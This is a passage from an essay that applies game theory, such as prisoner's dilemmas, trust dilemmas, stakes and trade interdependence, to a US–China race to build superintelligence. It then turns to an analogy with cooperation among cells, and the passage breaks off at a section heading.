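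The United States could avoid being attacked if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing to build it. It could try to hide the project, but the buildings, electricity and staff involved would make that difficult. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. If rivals can steal the technology by spying, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

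A government could attack a rival because it believed the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage were possible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that one is possible, because a state would have to make nuclear retaliation tolerable, which would take a series of technical successes. They note that researchers disagree widely about the likelihood of a war starting this way.

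*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. The paper also notes that politicians who think superintelligence is science fiction will underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Disbelief would therefore weaken two of the reasons not to race, the fear of being attacked and the fear of losing control.

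The threat of attack mainly lowers T, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates. A state that races alone gives its rival a strong reason to strike. The rival has less reason to start a war if it is also racing and might win the race.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States could reduce the danger by convincing its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this "restraint", although the United States would still build the AI. The promise would be hard to believe. A government that planned to dominate others would make the same promise, and the same sacrifices in advance, as one that did not, because both would want to avoid an attack in the meantime. Even a sincere government could change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or lose office to one with other plans. A stronger measure would be to keep many American AI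 chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

A promise that worked would have mixed effects on a race. Racing would carry less risk of attack for the United States, so its T would rise. But China would have less to lose by coming second, so its fear would fall.

The remaining danger is to the winner's own political system. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Racing makes this worse because a hurried, secret project leaves no time for public oversight. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

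Unlike loss of control, this harm falls only on the racer. It lowers T and P but leaves S unchanged, so it can remove fear as well as greed. In the RAND example, fear was 1.6. If racing also lowered a country's payoff by 2 points by damaging its own institutions, fear would be −0.4, and the country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

But the people who decide whether to race may not suffer that harm. A leader who expected to control the AI might see the concentration of power as a benefit. The argument also applies only to democracies. The Chinese leadership has no checks and balances of this kind to protect, though it might worry about a coup by whoever ran the project.

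### From danger to a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. This conclusion depends largely on their assumption that states care mainly about survival. Such a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, since it is already safe. But if a state also wants wealth or dominance, it can gain by racing, so whether it is in a trust dilemma depends on how large the dangers are.

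They also argue that even far-from-perfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race that a state would accept some uncertainty about its rival. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. (The numbers are given here in the order that matches their description of the game.) With these payoffs, a state would hold back if it were more than 11 per cent sure that its rival would too.

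However, another of their examples requires far more confidence. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it would build unless it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back. Crude inspections could be enough to sustain a treaty that needed 11 per cent confidence, but a treaty that needed 90 per cent might fail because of a few buildings whose purpose was unexplained.

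### Is first place decisive?

A state has to weigh these dangers against what it could gain by winning the AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would let a state dominate its rivals. If AI developed through numbered levels, a level 30 system might overwhelm a country whose best system was at level 15, but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. The winner would then need a long lead, which is hard to keep. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can keep out a powerful state's most determined operations. A state that is behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

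A rapid cycle of AI improving AI might give one state a large lead before others could respond. Those who argue that defection harms the defector reply that such a cycle would also make loss of control more likely, and that a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage to use.

They summarise their argument by changing one payoff at a time:

| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
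| The usual case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

The dangers of a race take up a large part of the paper but leave the game unchanged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract them only when both states race, which doesn't change the order of the payoffs, and only the order is supposed to matter. A lone racer would create some of the same danger, so T should fall as well, and the trust dilemma could appear sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but leave this out of the payoffs. If including it put P below S, the last row would become harmony.

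They take no view on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because a state's conduct affects its rival's. Racing may persuade the rival that it has no choice but to race too, and restraint makes the rival less likely to race. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI had yet begun. That view is harder to defend now that senior American officials describe one.

Their doubts about the value of finishing first also weaken the warnings of Katzke and Futerman. If winning isn't decisive, rivals have less reason to attack, and a runaway AI is less likely to overpower a state. An opponent of racing can still combine the two arguments by saying that a decisive prize is too dangerous to pursue and a modest one isn't worth the risk. But neither argument gives a government much reason to stop if it hopes for a prize in between, such as ten years of greater wealth and a better army,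 that doesn't threaten anyone's survival.

### A model of pausing and racing

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for self-interested states to hold back. In their model, each of two states either races to build superintelligence or pauses. A pause means a temporary halt that gives priority to safety, and a state that pauses can still be first. One of the two always wins, and how carefully the winner behaved determines the danger. The model has five quantities:

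- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects who wins.
- The safety level, *s*, is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

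The expected utility of state *i*, facing state *j*, is:

P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

The first half covers the cases where *i* wins, either safely or with a catastrophe. The second half covers the cases where *j* wins, and uses *j*'s level of safety.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are equally able. If one state races while the other pauses, the racer's odds are multiplied by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. At σ = 0.2, *B* is 0.75, and a state that races while an equally able rival pauses wins about 68 per cent of the time.

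For two equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.2, State A faces these chances:

| | A wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50.0% | 0% |
| Only A races | 57.7% | 10.2% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15.0% |
| Only B races | 32.1% | 10.2% |

If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of a safe win by 7.7 percentage points but raises the chance of catastrophe by 10.2 points, so A does better to pause when *C* is above about 0.76. If B races, pausing lowers A's chance of a safe win by 10.4 points and the chance of catastrophe by 4.8 points, so A does better to pause when *C* is above about 2.16.

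The general formulas for these two thresholds are:

Pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × *q* − 1

Pause if the rival races: *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^B − 1) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With *W* at 1 and two equal states, the thresholds divide the possible values of *C* into three games:

| Game | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.1 |
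|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | *C* below 0.76 | *C* below 1.59 |
| Trust dilemma | *C* from 0.76 to 2.16 | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 |
| Harmony | *C* above 2.16 | *C* above 8.86 |

When *W* is 1, second place is worth 0, so *C* = 1 means a catastrophe is as far below second place as victory is above it. Someone who thinks of catastrophe as human extinction might easily put *C* above 2.16. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Compton's ranking produces harmony. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction would put *C* at 0 and be in a prisoner's dilemma.

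In the trust dilemma, *C* also affects how much confidence a state needs. At σ = 0.2 and *C* = 1, a state should pause only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that its rival will. At *C* = 1.5, 30 per cent is enough.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas someone always succeeds, so σ measures only how much the outcome depends on luck. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that more of it favours a pause. It does so in their model because a racer gains less from its extra speed when luck matters more. At σ = 0.1, a lone racer of equal ability wins 82 per cent of the time, and a state that pauses against it has little chance of either winning or preventing a catastrophe, which is why the threshold for harmony rises so much.

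### Why this model can reach harmony

Unlike in RAND's one-shot model, a second racer adds to the danger here. If both states race, the winner will have been careless, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the risk falls to 10.2 per cent, because the pausing state may still win, and its victory would not cause a catastrophe. If *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more to the pausing state than the chance of victory it gives up.

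The result depends on whether the cautious state can win and whether its victory would end the danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. The cautious state would then have to stop the loser or persuade it to take more care. If it could do neither, pausing would do less to prevent a catastrophe.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

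Two unequal states can also reach what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* still at 1 and σ at 0.2. The leader would pause even if the laggard raced once *C* was above 0.27, because it would probably win anyway and has little need to risk racing. The laggard would pause too only if *C* were above 1.81, so Subversion occurs between these two values.

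At *C* = 1, for example, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 35 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.24. The leader's payoff falls from 0.80 to 0.60, but would fall to 0.53 if it raced too. The chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent if only the laggard races, a third of what it would be if both did. The leader's restraint is therefore rational and reduces the danger, but it doesn't produce a mutual limit.

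The leader loses almost five times as much from the laggard's racing as the laggard gains, so both could gain from a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. In this model, the leader could make second place more attractive by sharing the gains from winning. If *W* fell from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser received 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the laggard's threshold would drop from 1.81 to 0.97, and at *C* = 1 it would pause. The laggard would have to believe that the leader would still share after winning, which is similar to the promise that Patell and Guest consider so difficult to make credible.

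Writers disagree about whether a close race helps or hurts cooperation. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly equal. An article in Lawfare argues instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because both sides can then get powerful AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power.

The formulas partly support both. In the example with an 80 per cent favourite, both states race only when *C* is below 0.27. Two equal states are certain to race when *C* is below 0.76, and may still race through mistrust until it reaches 2.16. But equal states can also keep a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.76, while the unequal pair can do so only from 1.81. If the laggard catches up, an agreement is therefore possible over a wider range of *C*, but failing to reach one is more dangerous.

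### Testing the argument

The calculations show that self-interest can favour restraint, but not whether it does so now. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular account of the same research from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, treats that as a separate question. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are currently limited, but that growing concern about loss of control is improving them.

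A shared danger may not stop a state from racing if it believes its rival will race anyway. For equal states at σ = 0.2 and *C* = 1.5, each gets 0.50 if both hold back and 0.20 if both race. A state that holds back alone gets 0.17, so it would race if it were certain that the other would. Telling both governments more about the shared danger would help only if it raised *C* above 2.16 or made each more confident that the other would hold back.

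A state may also accept a small chance of catastrophe if the prize is large enough. *C* is the damage from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win, so it falls as the prize grows. Suppose a government puts the damage at 100. If it values a safe win at 50, *C* is 2, and two equal states at σ = 0.2 are in a trust dilemma. If it expects superintelligence to bring enormous wealth and values a safe win at 200, *C* is 0.5 and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, so the government can want to race even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

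The 15 per cent risk is the most doubtful number in the model. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but they report that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that severe or somewhat less severe. These estimates cover the overall danger of advanced AI, whereas the model requires the danger that racing adds compared with a pause, which Roussel and colleagues assume is perfectly safe. If a careful project would still carry a 10 per cent risk, racing might add only 5 percentage points.

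Simply replacing 15 per cent with 5 per cent has less effect than one might expect, because the formulas also assume that a racer who takes a third of the risk gets a third of the speed. It makes a large difference if the racer keeps the full gain in speed:

| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |
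| 5% risk, with a third of the speed gain | *C* above 1.21 | *C* above 1.70 |
| 5% risk, with the full speed gain | *C* above 4.28 | *C* above 9.61 |

In the last row, a state would keep an agreement, even when its rival is keeping it, only if the gap between second place and catastrophe were more than four times the gap between victory and second place. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger when most of the speed comes from taking serious risks than when cutting a few corners saves a lot of time.

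The model's pause also differs from what some proposed treaties would require. In the model, a state that pauses can keep working carefully and can still win, which is why its restraint reduces the danger when its rival races. Under an outright ban on superintelligence, a state that complied could not win. A rival that broke the ban would win unless someone stopped it, with the same 15 per cent chance of catastrophe as if both had raced.

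*C* would then cancel out, as the danger does in the RAND model. With equal states and *W* at 1, if one state raced, racing would be worth 0.425 more to the other than keeping the ban, however high *C* was. A severe enough catastrophe could still turn a ban into a trust dilemma, but not into harmony.

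## How a stake in the other side changes the game

Some opponents of the AI race argue, without relying on a shared danger, that states now depend on one another so heavily that each would share in any harm it did to the other. To remove the incentive to defect, that dependence would have to make defecting the worse choice whatever the other side does, which means bringing T below R and P below S.

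Dependence on the other side does not by itself remove the incentive to defect. In 1978 the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut found a way to measure dependence in a game with two players and two choices. As Syme and Balliet (2024) explain in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*, the method divides the variation in one player's payoff into parts that come from that player's own choice, the other's choice, and the combination of the two. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, State B's choice accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in State A's payoff, and A's own choice for only 15 per cent. Yet A still does better by racing, and the game gives it no reason to care how its choice affects B.

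### Counting the other side's payoff

A *stake* supplies that reason. It is the weight that a gain or loss to the other side has in one's own payoff. If A has a stake of *s* in B, its full payoff is:

A's own payoff + *s* × B's own payoff

When A's stake in B, *s*, is 0.5, A gains half a point whenever B gains one. At 0, A is indifferent to B, and at 1 it values B's gains as highly as its own. Suppose that cooperating takes *c* points from A and gives B *b* points. A gets *sb* points back, so A gains overall when *sb* is greater than *c*, which is the same as *s* being greater than *c*/*b*. If A loses 2 points and B gains 5, the stake must be above 0.4. Gilbert Roberts published this condition in 2005.

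Biologists already knew a special case, Hamilton's rule from 1964. It holds that natural selection favours helping a relative when *rb* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the relative's gain in reproduction, *c* is the helper's loss, and *r* is their genetic relatedness. Relatedness is how much more likely the two are to share a given gene variant than two random members of the population. Hamilton began with parental care. Each child has a 50% chance of carrying a given gene of the parent's, so selection favours a parent's sacrifice if the children gain more than twice what the parent loses.

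Roberts's version covers any interest that one organism has in another's success. In-laws share no recent ancestors, but *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* treats them as partners because they may have a common interest in the next generation. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay (2025) points out that animals resting in a tree's shade have a stake in keeping it alive, even though the tree is unaware of their help. For a state, the nearest equivalent is a rival whose success benefits it too, such as a customer that buys more as it grows richer.

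*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) compares interdependent organisms to riders on a Ferris wheel. Two riders in the same car rise and fall together, and two in neighbouring cars mostly do. Riders in opposite cars have a negative stake in each other, because one goes up as the other comes down.

The wheel is a slightly misleading picture because its riders merely move together, whereas Aktipis and colleagues' written definition requires each organism to influence the other's success. Two farms in the same drought have correlated harvests, but watering one does nothing for the other, so neither has a stake in the other. States that would all perish in the same AI catastrophe are in the same position. Each has a reason to avoid the catastrophe, but that gives it no reason to want the others to prosper.

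### How large a stake is enough

A stake changes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as follows:

| A's stake in B | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4 | Harmony |

If B holds back, racing raises A's own payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts B's from 3 to 0. A gains 2 and B loses 3, so A does better to hold back when its stake is above two thirds. If B races, racing in return raises A's own payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts B's from 5 to 1. A gains 1 and B loses 4, so a stake above one quarter is enough. In letters:

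Hold back against a restrained rival: *s* > (T − R)/(R − S)

Hold back against a racing rival: *s* > (P − S)/(T − P)

*Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) derives the same two fractions for a game in which one player decides whether to trust the other. Each fraction is what the racer gains divided by what its rival loses. A stake in the rival is therefore most effective against conduct that harms the rival a lot and gains the racer little.

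When the stake is between 0.25 and 0.67, the game is chicken. The stake removes fear, since A would hold back even if it knew that B was racing. But it only reduces greed, and A would still race if it expected B to hold back. Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani (2024) point out more generally, in *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict*, that a player can gain by harming a partner in whom it has a positive stake, if the direct benefit is large enough. Partial interdependence could even invite a breach, because if A knows that B has a stake of 0.5 in A, it can race and expect B to hold back.

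A stake of two thirds is large. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so siblings who followed Hamilton's rule in this matrix would still be playing chicken. The cells of a body, which usually have nearly identical genes, would be well past the threshold for harmony.

States have no genes in common, but they could create a stake by exchanging shares in what they earn from AI. If each gave the other a fraction *k* of its payoff, A would keep 1 − *k* of its own and receive *k* of B's, so it would make the same choices as if it had a stake of *k*/(1 − *k*) in B's payoff. Exchanging 20 per cent would create a stake of 0.25, and a stake of 0.67 would require exchanging 40 per cent. A treaty in which the United States and China each gave the other 40 per cent of the value of its AI would probably be harder to negotiate than a cap on training.

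The stake removes fear first here only because greed, at 2, is larger than fear, at 1. When fear is larger, the stake removes greed first, and an intermediate stake produces a trust dilemma instead of chicken. For example, if T were 3.5 instead of 5, greed would disappear at a stake of 0.17 and fear at 0.4.

*A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, by Alger and Weibull, finds a similar divide in how behaviour evolves. Evolution produces less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts when one side's cooperation makes the other's less worthwhile, and more when it makes the other's more worthwhile. The matrix with T at 5 is the first kind, because A loses 2 points by holding back if B holds back, but only 1 if B races.

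The threshold also varies considerably between models of the AI race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with enmity *e* toward a rival values the rival's success at 1 − *e*, which is its stake in that success. In their two-team example, a stake of 0.5 was enough to make both teams take full care.

The RAND model's result is much less encouraging. In the example with a danger of 1, the payoffs were T = 6.6, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3.4. A stake above 0.23 removes greed, but removing fear takes a stake above 1, so a state would have to care more about its rival than about itself. A second racer adds no danger in that model, so by joining the race it only moves 1.6 points of expected payoff from its rival to itself, and a state with a stake below 1 still gains from that transfer. If the second racer did add danger, and this lowered each country's payoff by another 0.5, the threshold for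 removing fear would fall to 0.52.

Evolutionary models give another reason not to expect too much of a stake by itself. *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping* models individuals who can help one another survive, where help typically benefits the recipient several times more than it harms the helper. In groups of two, where each should matter most to the other, substantial helping evolved if individuals could return favours. When they couldn't, and had only a stake in each other's survival, very little helping evolved.

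### Trade that a rupture would end

Trade can give a state a stake in its rival's prosperity, as when a growing China buys more American goods. But people who expect trade to keep the peace usually have a different reason, that a breach would end the trade. A state would then hold back to protect its own income, even if it didn't care how its rival fared.

Suppose that trade is worth *d* to each state, that the original payoffs already include it, and that it stops as soon as either state races. R stays at 3, while T falls to 5 − *d*, P to 1 − *d* and S to −*d*. Greed is now 2 − *d*, so it disappears when *d* is above 2. Fear is still 1, because once the rival races, trade stops whatever the other state does. With *d* above 2, the game is therefore a trust dilemma, and no amount of trade turns it into harmony.

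More trade does make the trust dilemma easier to solve. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival will hold back with a probability above 1/(*d* − 1). This threshold is 50 per cent when *d* is 3 and 10 per cent when *d* is 11.

The argument assumes that the first breach destroys all the trade. If instead the first state to race costs each side 3 points of trade, and the second costs each side 2 more, then T is 2, R is 3, S is −3 and P is −4, which is harmony. The trade that survives the first breach gives the injured state a reason not to race in return. Third countries could have the same effect if they punished each racer separately, because a state would still have its own trade with them to lose after its rival had defected. A penalty of more than 2 points that fell only on states that raced would produce harmony.

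A stake and a rupture can together remove the incentive to defect even when neither would do so alone. In this matrix, a stake of 0.3 removes fear but leaves greed, so the game becomes chicken. Losing 1 point of trade removes neither, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With both, R is 3.9, T is 3.7, S is 0.2 and P is 0, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. The strongest argument from interdependence probably combines the two, since it then needs much less of each than an argument that relies on one alone.

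### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The stake can also be negative. A state that values its lead over a rival has a negative stake, because it counts the rival's gains as losses. In the original matrix, greed is 2 − 3*s* and fear is 1 − 4*s*. At *s* = −0.5 they rise to 3.5 and 3, while the benefit of mutual restraint over mutual racing shrinks from 2 points to 1. At *s* = −1 that benefit is zero, so the two states have nothing to negotiate about.

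Scholars of international relations have argued about this for decades. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) summarizes liberals as holding that states pursue whatever benefits them overall, and realists as holding that states want to gain more than their potential rivals. In 1988, Joseph Grieco expressed the realist view as a formula in which a state's utility is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much it minds a gap between them. This amounts to a stake of −*k*/(1 + *k*). A state that minds the gap as much as it values its own payoff has a *k* of 1 and a stake of −0.5.

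Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but finds that they matter much less among several states, or when the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The AI race has two leading players, so the first exception gives little reason for optimism.

In a trust dilemma, suppose a state gets 5 if both sides hold back, 3 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if it alone holds back. Mutual restraint remains an equilibrium until the stake, meaning the weight each state puts on the other's payoff, falls below −0.4. But even mild rivalry makes that equilibrium harder to reach. At a stake of −0.2, a state must be more than 58 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too, up from 33 per cent when it is indifferent to the rival's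 payoff.

Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, traced the concern for relative gains to the threat of war. A state worries about a gap if its rival could use the advantage to attack, and if fighting would do little enough damage to be worth considering. On this view, *s* depends on circumstances rather than being a fixed attitude. Anything that made a lead in AI less useful as a weapon would raise *s*.

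Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a negative stake to AI. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the *rivalry coefficient*, so the state's stake in its rival's capability is −ψ. A state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and Catalini and colleagues conclude that rivals in this prisoner's dilemma will cut safety to the lowest level they can get away with.

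When ψ is below 1, the formula alone does not produce a prisoner's dilemma. If both states give up 10 units of capability, each loses 10 units of security and gets back 10ψ through its rival's loss. At ψ = 0.5, each ends up 5 units less secure, so both would rather race, and the game is what Oye calls deadlock. Adding a benefit from safer development, which the argument depends on but the formula omits, can make the game a prisoner's dilemma. At ψ = 1, neither state loses any security in a joint slowdown, so even a small gain in safety would make it worthwhile. The more a state cares about its position relative to its rival, the less it loses when both slow down by the same amount.

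In the matrix, by contrast, a stake of −1 left nothing to negotiate, because the stake there covers everything that happens to the rival, including its safety, while ψ covers only capability. A government can want to stay ahead of China in AI without wanting a Chinese laboratory to lose control of a model. Stewart and colleagues give the example of two footballers who play for the same club but different countries, and so have a positive stake in each other one week and a negative one the next. They also argue that people often misjudge their stakes by relying on stereotypes about a whole group. A government could make the same mistake by treating every Chinese success as an American loss.

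If a stake is negative enough, a state will accept a loss to harm its rival. Stewart and colleagues call this spite. At *s* = −0.5, a state would give up 1 point to make its rival lose more than 2. The sabotage in Root's model could be worthwhile for such a state even if it brought no direct benefit.

Current policy seems to be reducing each country's stake in the other. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), both governments describe AI as a contest with a zero-sum component, and officials would almost certainly refuse to approve joint research because of export and investment controls. The rhetoric is weak evidence of what either government values, but the controls are better evidence because they remove projects from which both countries could have gained.

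### When only one side depends on the other

Two states can have unequal stakes in each other. Suppose A has a stake of 0.1 in B, and B has a stake of 0.8 in A. With the payoffs in the original matrix, A races whatever B does, and B holds back whatever A does. Only B, the more dependent state, shows restraint, and before counting their stakes in each other, A gets 5 and B gets 0. Because A races, a stake of 0.5 would also be enough to make B hold back.

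*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of simulated games for training AI agents, includes scores for how much Samsung and Sony depended on each other. Each score is a weighted average across types of dependence, such as supply and shared intellectual property. Samsung's dependence on Sony is 0.64, and Sony's on Samsung is 0.86. If these scores were stakes in the original matrix, Sony would always cooperate, but Samsung would defect, for a full payoff of 5 instead of the 4.92 it would get by cooperating. The scores rest on expert judgement, so such a small difference deserves little weight. But the example shows that two partners can depend heavily on each other and still fall short of mutual cooperation.

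B may not mind, because with a stake of 0.8 it gets a full payoff of 4 from A's victory, compared with 1.8 if both had raced. If the stake reflects real benefits, such as a guaranteed share of what A earns, B is well compensated for not racing. But A is still racing, so the danger that a joint limit was supposed to prevent remains.

Unequal trade leads to a different result. Suppose a rupture would lower A's payoff by 1 point and B's by 6. A is still in a prisoner's dilemma, B is now in a trust dilemma, and both race. B, the more dependent state, loses far more from the rupture, but its dependence doesn't stop either state from racing.

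Syme and Balliet treat unequal dependence as a form of power, and note that it can destabilise the exchange of favours in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The weaker side can respond by finding other partners. Barclay shows how much this can reduce its stake in the current one. Suppose that cooperation with a partner brings a net gain of 2 per round and would last another ten rounds on average. If the partner can't be replaced, saving it is worth up to 20. With a 75 per cent chance of finding an equally good replacement, saving it is worth only 5. In experiments that Barclay describes, people were less willing to rescue a cooperative partner when a good alternative was available. A state that builds its own chip industry or finds new suppliers protects itself against pressure, but it also cares less about what happens to its old partner.

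A state may also misjudge how large a stake its rival has in it. In the trust game of Barclay and colleagues, one side can prove its stake by making a gift before the other decides whether to trust it. To deter cheats, the giver must lose more on the gift than a cheat would gain by winning trust and betraying it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a gift that takes 5 from the giver and is worth 2 to the recipient would deter every cheat. But only a giver with a stake above 0.75 would find it worth making, so some states that meant to keep their word would not make it either.

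## Why cells cooperate, and whether states resemble them

An animal's cells come close to the total interdependence that would turn a prisoner's dilemma into harmony. Their distant ancestors fed and divided on their own. Papoli Yazdi, Siddiq and colleagues write in *The Evolution of Interdependent Cell Cycles During the Transition to Multicellularity* that such cells became "obligately dependent" on one another, so that none could survive or reproduce without the rest. An adult human has roughly 30 trillion cells, and almost all of them will leave no descendants once the body dies. Many die early for the benefit of the others, as skin cells do when they harden into the body's outer layer.

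States might come to cooperate as cells did. Countries that once fed and armed themselves now rely on one another for fuel, medicines and computer chips. If dependence ended most of the competition among cells, perhaps it can also end the competition among states, and with it the incentive to race in AI.

The comparison has had serious defenders. In *Nonzero* (2000), the American journalist Robert Wright argued that evolution and human history have both tended to join separate units into larger cooperative wholes because the units stood to gain from it. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist, treated world society as a living system in *The Global Superorganism* (2007) and expected this to bring more cooperation and more global institutions. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, starts from the cell and, in a passage quoted in Corfield's *Michael Levin*, extends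 the pattern of multicellularity and cancer to people's ability to merge into larger social structures. The podcast Musing Mind invited him to discuss whether cities, economies and even societies are intelligent systems that people belong to without knowing it. None of these works is about a treaty on AI, so using them to predict how states will treat one requires a further inference.

### Why a cell gains little by defecting

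Almost every cell in an animal descends from one fertilised egg and carries nearly the same genes. *Games of multicellularity* (2016) models cells that stay together after they divide and play the prisoner's dilemma within their group. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of a cooperating cell get 3 each, while two copies of a defecting cell get 1 each. Defecting would still give a higher payoff against any given partner, but a defector's partners are mostly other defectors. States aren't grouped with copies of themselves in this way. If the United States holds back, that doesn't mean China will too, though it may help persuade China to do so.

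Starting each body from a single cell restores the genetic match between its cells in every generation. Suppose 10 per cent of the cells in a colony carry a gene for cheating. If the colony reproduces by breaking in two, both halves start with about 10 per cent cheats, which can spread further. If it instead releases single cells that each grow into a new colony, nine in ten of the new colonies contain no cheats, and the rest contain only cheats and do badly.

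Colonies don't always reproduce in the way that purges cheats. In *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019) calculated which life cycles make a population grow fastest under every kind of two-player game between cells. In the great majority of games, the fastest-growing life cycle involved either releasing single cells or splitting into two clusters of about equal size. Cells in the model switch type at random as they divide, so the result reflects growth rates and doesn't depend on purging inherited cheats.

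In most animals, only the *germ line*, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, has descendants outside the body. A liver cell that divided without limit would gain no lasting advantage, because its line ends when the body dies. Its genes reach the next generation only through the copies in the germ line, so its stake in the body's success is nearly 1.

Competition among bodies favours those whose cells cooperate, because a body full of cheating cells leaves fewer offspring than its rivals. Genes that restrain cheating therefore spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) describes this as a tension between levels that exists even inside cells, where what helps a part copy itself may not help the group around it. *Evolution of cooperation in two-level Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ispolatov and Doebeli, 2026) models the game at two levels. Individuals play against other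 members of their group, while each group plays against its nearest neighbours and can split or die out.

Cells evolved to cooperate because bodies whose cells cooperated less lost out to bodies whose cells cooperated more. No such selection acts on the world's states as a group, because there are no rival worlds to replace ours if its states ruin it by racing one another. The analogy fits a single country better, since countries compete with one another and gain when their own citizens work together. But each country then corresponds to an animal, and animals of the same species often fight, so the analogy could be used to predict an AI race.

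### How the body polices its cells

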